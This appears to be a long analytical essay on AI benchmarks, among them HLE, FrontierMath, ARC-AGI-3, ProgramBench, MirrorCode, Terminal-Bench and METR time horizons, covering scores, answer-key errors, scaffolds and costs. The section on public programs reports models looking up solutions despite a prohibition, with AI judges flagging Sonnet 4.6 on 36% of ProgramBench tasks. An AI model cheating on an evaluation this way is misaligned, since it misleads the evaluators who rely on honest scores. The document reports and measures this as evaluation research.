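| Claude Opus 5 | 54.9% (text only) | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 57.2% |

Tools seem to add about eight points, but the questions are public and people discuss them online, so it's hard to tell how much of that gain comes from research and how much from finding the answers. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known pages about the exam, had another model check every transcript for copied answers, and marked those answers wrong. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score without tools includes answers from the older Opus 4.8, which answered the 9% of questions that Fable 5 refused.

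### How many of its answers are wrong?

A question with a wrong answer key passes the first selection step because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. The review that followed was not strict enough to catch all of these questions, since reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take them more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for biology, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It used an AI agent to compare each answer with the scientific literature and had human experts evaluate a sample. It concluded that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. For example, the answer key lists oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, although physicists have made only a few atoms of it and it is probably a solid. The exam's organisers commissioned further expert reviews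 and found lower rates of disagreement with the key, about 18% in biology, chemistry and health and 15% in the public set overall.

If models can't legitimately earn those 15%, the ceiling is near 85%. The best score with tools is 20 points below that, so scores on the original exam still have some room to rise. Voss puts human experts at about 90% but cites no source. That figure can't describe one person, because nobody is an expert in 100 subjects. Even a panel of specialists would lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong.

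The organisers have prepared for models reaching this limit. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes HLE-Rolling, a version that the Center for AI Safety keeps correcting and in which the organisers have replaced easy questions with harder, previously unpublished ones. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched from the original to HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Fable 5.1 60%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places in November.

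HLE-Diamond's separate scores for reasoning and knowledge are more informative than its total. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 78% on reasoning, so Opus 5.5's lead came entirely from knowledge, where it scored 58% to GPT-6 Astra's 50%. Much of the gap between the best models on this exam now comes from how many obscure facts they know.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI applied the same idea to mathematics in FrontierMath, released in November 2024. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems unpublished. Each has a definite answer that a program can check, often a large number or a complicated expression, so a guess is almost never right. The first three tiers run from hard undergraduate problems to research-level ones. At release, the leading models solved under 2% of the original set. Epoch AI added a harder Tier 4 in 2025. It also has a separate collection of problems that no mathematician has solved.

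On the second version of Tier 4, OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Nearly all of these percentages are consistent with a set of 41 problems, which would mean Astra missed one.

Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, points out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This is a fair reason to be careful about Astra's lead of about four problems over Fable 5.1, but it can't explain why Anthropic's models also solve almost nine in ten. A more basic limit is that the program checks only the final answer, so a model can earn the point by inferring the answer from a pattern, without the proof a mathematician would have to give.

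### Puzzles that people find easy

Harder exams test knowledge that most people lack. François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI grid puzzles in 2019 to need almost no knowledge, because he wanted to test how well a solver learns something new. Language models did poorly on them for years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the series, launched the harder ARC-AGI-2 three months later. GPT-6 Astra scores 98.5% on the first version and 95.0% on the second.

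ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to try the controls, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it, over several levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes as well as whether it finishes, so blind trial and error scores badly.

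ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which doesn't mean that everyone can. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level, according to a passage, apparently from ARC Prize, that brianpeiris posted on the forum Lemmy. The baseline for actions also excludes everyone who gave up, which makes it harder to beat than an average over all players.

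ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays and found, among other problems, that the models often noticed correctly what an action did but built a false theory of the game around it. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the scaffold.

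With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other one, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
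| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra needs hardly any extra reasoning effort, so the standard scaffold in large part measures how well a model takes notes. ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard scaffold treats every company's model alike, while the adapter is closer to how customers use Astra. OpenAI published only Astra's 99.9%, beside 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its footnote about the changed settings mentions only Astra. If the other models ran on the standard scaffold, the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Opus 5's 30.2%, which is still a doubling in about two months.

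On the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. Instead, it found that models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or more than $139 per game, since it used only some of the 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human players much less, about $13 per game attempted plus $5 for each game completed.

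A purpose-built system called Tycho finished a set of these games before Astra did. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* credits it with 100% on the public demonstration games in late July. Tycho has a model write a runnable simulation of each game, tests the simulation against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. Its designers could study the public games in advance, so its score is weaker evidence than a score on unpublished games.

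Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is another kind of easy test, with 544 elementary questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four correctly. The five best models answer 96% to 98% of single questions correctly but average 85.8% on whole families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with 92.4%.

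Most of that drop comes from requiring all four answers to be right. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right 88.5% of the time. The low family scores are still useful to anyone who wants to automate a routine job, where one failure in four matters. But Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Like Humanity's Last Exam, the test therefore over-represents what models are bad at, and its error rates shouldn't be taken as typical of easy questions.

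### What a high score leaves out

A high score on GPQA Diamond is good evidence that a model can answer graduate-level science questions that a clever outsider with a search engine can't. A high score on Humanity's Last Exam shows that a model has rare knowledge and can reason with it, although errors in the answer key make scores above a certain level unreliable. FrontierMath also tests long calculations that the model can't have copied from a published solution. All three exams supply questions that have one short answer, so they don't test whether a model can find such questions itself, which is much of a scientist's work.

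ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, since the player has to discover the goal. But ARC Prize says Astra's result does not prove general intelligence. The games are small, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed way to win.

A model can score nearly perfectly on these tests and still do poorly on ordinary office documents. GDP.pdf, a test in Artificial Analysis's October index, has 100 tasks that require answers based on long PDF documents, and an answer counts only if it meets every item on a marking list. No model passed more than 33% of these tasks, even though GPT-6 Astra had already solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

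## Can larger software tasks replace SWE-bench?

Each SWE-bench task is a single repair. Several newer benchmarks use much larger tasks, such as rebuilding a whole program or improving one over many rounds of competition. They mostly test the finished program's behavior, so a model can choose its own function names and still pass. These benchmarks leave the best models more room to improve. But a large task can be easier than a small one if the model can check its work against tests as it goes, and scores depend heavily on how much time and money the evaluator allows.

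### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

ProgramBench comes from members of the team behind SWE-bench. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, took 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, and removed the source code. Each task then has four steps:

1. The agent receives the compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the instructions for users. It also gets any files it couldn't make itself, such as images.
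2. It writes a new program in any language it likes, without internet access. It can run the original on any input to see what happens.
3. It has to finish within 1,000 steps and six hours.
4. Hidden tests run the new program and compare its output, and any files it creates, with the original's. The median task has 770 tests, and the agent has to pass every one to resolve the task.

This design removes most of the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. If a test expects a strange error message, the agent can see that message by running the same command on the original program. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option missing from the program's documentation. An AI agent wrote the tests. In a sample of 100 programs, they exercise 79.7% of the code on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. A program that passes them all could still behave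 differently from the original on some inputs.

None of the nine models in the paper resolved a single task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of tasks. Within days, GPT-5.5 had resolved one task, using C at one setting of reasoning effort and Python at another (Lieret, 2026).

Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode on the same principle. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results in April, and the full benchmark of 25 programs followed in June. MirrorCode differs from ProgramBench mainly in what it gives the agent. Only about a third of the tests are hidden, and the agent can run the rest as often as it wants. On the leaderboard, each attempt can last up to seven days and use up to ten billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

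### One MirrorCode task from start to score

Gotree is a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. In Epoch AI's description, an agent rebuilding such a program starts with the compiled original, its documentation and a set of example tests. It works in an isolated container with a command line and a text editor. It can try any command on the original, write its own version and call a tool that scores this version on the example tests. When the session grows too long for the model's context window, the scaffold condenses the earlier part.

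After the agent submits its program, the evaluators copy it to a second container that doesn't contain the original, so the agent can't pass off the original as its own work. They run all the tests, including the hidden ones, and compare the output and error messages with the original's. The program fails a test if either differs even slightly.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI believes would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best attempts passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only one for a rarely used command that changes date annotations. MirrorCode counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so gotree is officially unsolved, although Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect.

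This rule becomes stricter as the number of tests grows. A program that handled 99.95% of possible inputs correctly would pass 2,001 randomly chosen tests only about 37% of the time. With 14,645 tests, the most in any ProgramBench task, its chance would be below 0.1%. Real tests overlap, so the true effect is smaller, but many tasks counted as unsolved can still be nearly finished. ProgramBench therefore also reports the number of tasks for which a model's program passes 95% of the tests. Yang and colleagues advise using such partial scores only to compare models, because a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw.

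### Competing instead of copying

Both of these benchmarks use the original program as the standard for correctness. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) gives models a goal instead. Two models each write a program that plays a game, such as poker or a battle between tanks, and the programs play each other for 15 rounds. Before every round, each model has up to 30 turns to edit its code. It starts with a brief description of the setting and starter code that includes the rules and example players, and it receives the game logs after each round. It keeps nothing from earlier rounds except what it has saved in its files, and it can't see its opponent's code.

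The model that wins more rounds wins the tournament. Yang and colleagues ran 1,680 tournaments between eight models in six games and converted the win rates into Elo ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1389, narrowly ahead of GPT-5 at 1360 and o3 at 1343. Sonnet 4.5 was fourth at poker, so the overall order depends on the choice of games.

CodeClash has no ceiling because a stronger opponent is always possible. But its Elo ratings only compare players with one another, so they would show no progress if every model improved equally. Testing models against a fixed program written by a human solves this problem. Sonnet 4.5 lost every round to one written by an expert.

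Yang and colleagues later added ladders of 58 and 264 human-written programs, which a model climbs by beating one program after another. No model reached the top of either ladder, but the ranks are hard to interpret. The paper describes GPT-5 mini's ranks of 57 of 58 and 260 of 264 as the best. If rank 1 is the weakest opponent, GPT-5 mini almost finished both ladders, which hardly fits the paper's conclusion that a substantial gap to human experts remains. If rank 1 is the strongest opponent, GPT-5 mini's results are the worst of the four models listed.

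The paper also argues that models adapt poorly after a setback. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Part of this drop would appear even if models adapted well, since a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. A fairer test would compare rounds against the same opponent.

### A benchmark that replaces its own tasks

Terminal-Bench has smaller tasks that cover more kinds of work. Each task has its own tests and its own environment, such as a faulty database or a half-built machine-learning system. The agent may use the internet but is instructed not to look for solutions to the task. Evaluators copy its finished files to a separate container and check them there. In version 3.0, these files included circuit designs, formal proofs and music scores as well as programs.

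The current version of Terminal-Bench, 4.0, has 66 tasks, each with an eight-hour time limit. Its maintainers keep adding, repairing and removing tasks, but when only the second digit of the version number changes, users regrade saved work instead of doing new runs. Developers still report the results. For example, The Next Web (2026) included Terminal-Bench 4.0 among the headline scores for GPT-6 Astra in September.

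According to Vellum, OpenAI's table gives Astra 57.7% on Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5.1 55.8%, Claude Opus 5 52.3%, Fable 5 42.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.3%. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is little more than one task in 66, and each score has a standard error of about six points, so these results can't support OpenAI's claim that Astra is the best model for software engineering to date.

### What the budget buys

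On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 cost $3.81 per task, or about $760 for the full set. GPT-5.4 cost $0.33 per task and averaged 16 model calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 per task but did worse than Opus 4.7. The agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits on time and steps did not hold the models back.

That conclusion is probably right about the limits, but the models may have been capable of more. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single turn, so a scaffold that told it to keep testing might have raised its score. The paper used each company's default settings, whereas the leaderboard entry for GPT-5.5 used very high reasoning effort, which may account for some of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

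Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objects that many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, too little for a serious attempt at a large project. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. MirrorCode's leaderboard now stops runs after seven days, so even its scores partly reflect what its organisers are willing to pay for. The leaderboard requires 90 runs per model, because each of the 15 larger programs is rebuilt three times in each of two languages. If every run cost as much as the gotree run, about $251, evaluating one model would cost about $22,600.

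Each model added to CodeClash requires more new tournaments than the last. CodeClash runs ten tournaments for every pair of models in each of six games, so adding a ninth model takes 480 new tournaments, at an average of 75 minutes each.

Scaffolds can change models' ranking as well as their scores. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex CLI and Fable 5 at 83.1% with Anthropic's Claude Code. With Terminal-Bench's own scaffold, Terminus 2, Fable 5 leads by 80.4% to 78.2%. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, but GPT-5.5's five-point drop is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models. A company choosing a coding tool should compare the combinations of model and scaffold it can buy, while a researcher comparing models needs to use the same scaffold for all of them.

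Time limits also affect scores. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Fable 5 scored 33.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4%. Version 4.0 has more generous resources, 19 repaired tasks and eight fewer tasks overall, and OpenAI's table lists scores of 42.0% and 37.3% on it. Fable 5 gained about eight points without any change to the model, and went from a near tie to a lead of 4.7 points. The settings of the two evaluations may also have differed, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the new time limit.

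Using more tokens doesn't reliably produce a better result. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* observes that Sonnet 5's higher effort setting greatly raised its costs without a proportional gain in solved tasks. A single attempt at a MirrorCode program may use more tokens than Opus 5 used for its whole Terminal-Bench run.

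### When the original program is public

The source code of SQLite and most other programs in these benchmarks is on the internet, so models have probably seen it in training. Ofir Press, who also worked on ProgramBench, argues that the tests are still valid because scores start near 0%, which shows that models don't simply memorize the answers (Press, 2026). This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't rule out partial help from training and is weak evidence about later models. The ProgramBench paper notes that the same method of making tasks could produce training data.

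Yang and colleagues also made the models write in a different language from the original program's, which should lower the score of a model that is reciting code. The scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell, but those of all three GPT models rose by 4.2%. The GPT models may have switched to a language they handle better, since Python's share of the solutions grew from 36% to 51%. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of language choice.

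Epoch AI tested models for signs of memorization and compared these with the results. Models rebuilt some programs without showing signs of having memorized them, and failed to rebuild others despite showing such signs. Epoch AI concludes that memorization may have contributed to the results but was not the main factor. Only three of the 25 programs are private, which is too few to measure the contribution precisely. Models on the leaderboard also write in Ada, for which much less training material exists than for Go.

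Internet access creates a more direct risk, because agents can look up solutions. Terminal-Bench says that telling agents not to do this is surprisingly effective, but ProgramBench's results give reason for doubt. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but prohibited cheating, a panel of nine AI judges flagged Sonnet 4.6 on 36% of tasks, Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so the rates are uncertain. ProgramBench solutions are also unusually easy to find online, though Terminal-Bench had to remove two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

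### How quickly the scores are rising

The table shows the highest dated scores for the benchmarks that use fixed tasks. The ProgramBench rows come from the ProgramBench (2026) paper and leaderboard. The MirrorCode row comes from The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and the last row for Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026).

| Benchmark | Date in 2026 | Leading model | Score |
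|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench, all tests passed | May 6 | None | 0% |
| ProgramBench, all tests passed | May 11 | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% |
| ProgramBench, at least 95% passed | May 6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% |
| ProgramBench, at least 95% passed | May 11 | GPT-5.5 | 13.5% |
| MirrorCode | June | Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | May 1 | GPT-5.5 | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | October 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.6% |
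| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | September | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% |

The five-day jump in ProgramBench scores does not show a rate of progress, because GPT-5.5 was already available when the paper appeared but was not included in it. MirrorCode scores started much closer to the maximum, although Clark (2026) noted in July, in *Import AI 466*, that its hardest tasks were still unsolved.

Terminal-Bench has the longest history. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, reported scores below 65% for all models. By October, the three best models on version 2.1 were within two points of each other, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it. Version 4.0 may not stay useful much longer, since OpenAI's best score on it rose by 20 points between GPT-5.6 Sol in July and Astra in September.

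### Why a larger task can be easier

Opus 4.7 failed to resolve any of ProgramBench's 200 tasks, the smallest of which is a 212-line program. It scored 56% on MirrorCode, where it rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit almost perfectly. Program size can't explain this difference. MirrorCode's larger budget probably helped, but Opus 4.7 usually stopped on ProgramBench long before its time ran out.

Visible tests are a more likely explanation. They show the agent what is still wrong, which gives it a reason to continue and a specific fault to fix. A ProgramBench agent could get similar feedback by comparing its program with the original, but it has to come up with the test cases itself and has no way to measure how many it has missed. Giving ProgramBench agents two thirds of the tests, as MirrorCode does, would show how much of the difference comes from visible tests.

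Most software projects offer neither a finished copy to imitate nor a full set of tests. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, an online summary of Epoch AI's April report, quotes the report's condition that models need "a detailed, checkable specification". Developers starting a new product rarely have one, because they still have to find out what users want, and that may change after the first version. They also have to maintain the code, but ProgramBench and MirrorCode grade only a program's behaviour, so an untidy program scores as well as a tidy one that behaves the same way. Among ProgramBench's more successful solutions, the median had three code files, compared with 15 in the original.

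CodeClash comes closer to these conditions because a model has to decide what to improve. Giving models more information didn't always help them win. In one experiment on the game Core War, models could read their opponent's code from the previous round. Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99.3% of rounds and won slightly less often than it had without access. GPT-5 looked in only 12.8% of rounds and won more often. These models are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models would do with the same information.

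Complete tests don't make every large job easy either. In June, Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced three separate challenges that give the agent an extensive set of tests from the start and set no time limit. One is to build a graphics renderer that follows two versions of a web standard. With the Devin scaffold, Fable 5 scored 96.4% on the tests for the first version but only 20.5% on those for the second. Another challenge is to make the compiler for the Rust programming language faster. The tests measure the effect of every change but don't show which change to try. After 12 hours, Opus 4.8 had not significantly improved the compiler, and its attempts at optimization had made it slower.

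## Can human working time serve as a unit of difficulty?

The results on ProgramBench and MirrorCode showed that program size is a poor guide to difficulty. METR instead rates a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's score is a length of time, called its time horizon, which can keep rising as long as METR can find longer tasks. The best models' time horizon rose from about four minutes in 2023 to about a working week in 2026. Outside reanalyses have found a largely similar pace. Each model's horizon is much less certain, mainly because METR has timed people on very few of its longest tasks.

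### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group measures it:

1. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt each task against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person.
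2. The model attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for attempts that passed by cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's results. The curve gives the chance of success for any length of task, and the horizon is the length at which it crosses 50%.

If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

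p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

The logarithm counts the doublings between the task's length and the horizon. The slope *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's formula uses natural logarithms, which changes the value of *b* but not the curve.

A hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 1-hour task is three doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.8 and the chance of success is 86%. A 64-hour task is three doublings longer, so the chance is 14%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, which takes ln(4)/0.6 = 2.31 halvings of the task's length to reach. The 80% horizon is therefore 8 hours halved 2.31 times, or about 1.6 hours.

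| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 14% |

The top row shows that an 8-hour horizon offers little assurance to someone who needs near-certain results. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 80% horizons it does publish come from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% ones, so they aren't independent measurements. METR (2026) warns that a model that improves on the hardest tasks can get a lower 80% horizon because its curve becomes flatter.

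The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Tasks that take people a similar time can also differ a lot in difficulty for a model, so a 2-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on every 2-hour task. When GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

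### The scale runs short of tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The new suite has 66 short software tasks, 157 software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks from HCAST, and five research engineering tasks from RE-Bench. The number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours.

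The measured speed of progress also depends partly on which tasks METR uses. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old suite, compared with every 131 days on the new one. Switching to the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one early version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The table shows how uncertainty grew as models approached the end of the suite. The first five rows are the January estimates. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and METR's more exact figure is 11 hours 59 minutes.

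| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12.5 |

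Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. She puts more weight on a simpler measure, the number of long tasks Opus 4.6 solved. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably.

METR examined how much its estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on its own choices. In March, it had removed a term from its fitting procedure that made all the curves slightly too flat, and this correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Excluding the public tasks reduced the corrected estimate from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done so well on the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate.

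Counting Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes improved its record but lowered its 50% horizon to 9 hours. Those few failures had flattened the curve, so it took longer to drop to 50%. Without them, the curve fell more steeply. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours. METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data and found that reasonable ones lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

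In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It also added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Version 1.1, released less than four months earlier, could no longer reliably measure the best model.

### The update of November 2026

METR extended the scale on November 20 with a new suite, TH2, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The suite includes much longer tasks than version 1.1, as well as open-ended ones that a program can't mark. The same update introduces an index called MCI. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons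 are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. METR's original trend, which covered 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months, or just over a threefold increase per year. The new rate is closer to version 1.1's doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023.

The new figures fit the old ones fairly well. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, a doubling every 3.6 months gives about 46 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra. But this is weak confirmation, because the starting point could be anywhere between 5 and 66 hours. The rise is clearer when compared with Cotra's forecast. In January, her median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, she had raised her guess to over 100 hours.

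Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. On the older tasks, METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If that also holds for TH2, a task labelled as 40 hours could take a person anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Such errors partly cancel out over many tasks, unless the estimators consistently guess too high or too low.

The open-ended tasks test judgment that matters for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

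Performance on the design task has improved, however. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". This rating and the finding that no design was useful can both be right only if the bar is lower than the standard for a design METR would actually use. METR's researchers are well placed to judge, because they design evaluations for a living and would use a good proposal themselves.

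These results can't go on the time-horizon chart because a move from one verbal grade to another has no doubling time, and METR has only a few judgment tasks. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore describes work with clear success criteria, and nobody has a comparable figure for research judgment.

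### Is every doubling the same step?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption on the 228 tasks of version 1.1, using the results of 26 models. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. The paper estimates each task's difficulty from the models' results, the task's length and its similarity to other tasks. It then fits a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, to the relationship between difficulty and human time.

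The line is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To test whether the bend was real, they repeatedly fitted their statistical models to about four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the bend matters mainly for the early part of METR's chart.

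The overall trend still holds. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line method. The straight line fits the suite as a whole well enough to track ability, even where its conversion into minutes is wrong. So the steady rise on METR's chart is real, but the minutes on its axis are less trustworthy than the slope.

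The finding is more worrying for tasks longer than 30 hours, where there could be another flat stretch. A model might then go from a horizon of one week to several with only a small gain in ability. If the stretch were unusually steep instead, real progress would hardly move the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship should continue, and recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons.

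Lewis (2026) makes the broader objection in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, where one more unit always means the same increase. This is a good reason not to say that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable. But hours still have a practical meaning that a percentage on an exam lacks. A company that wants to know whether a model can take over half-day programming jobs doesn't need each extra hour to mean the same increase in ability.

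The trend also supports forecasts less well than it appears to on the chart. METR prefers an exponential curve because it fitted METR's March 2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of version 1.1, fitted four reasonable growth models that match the past equally well but give very different forecasts.

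### How wrong could the human times be?

The method treats the length of every task as known. But METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 and used an expert's estimate instead. Even measured times vary a lot. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how this uncertainty affects the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Allowing for random error in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

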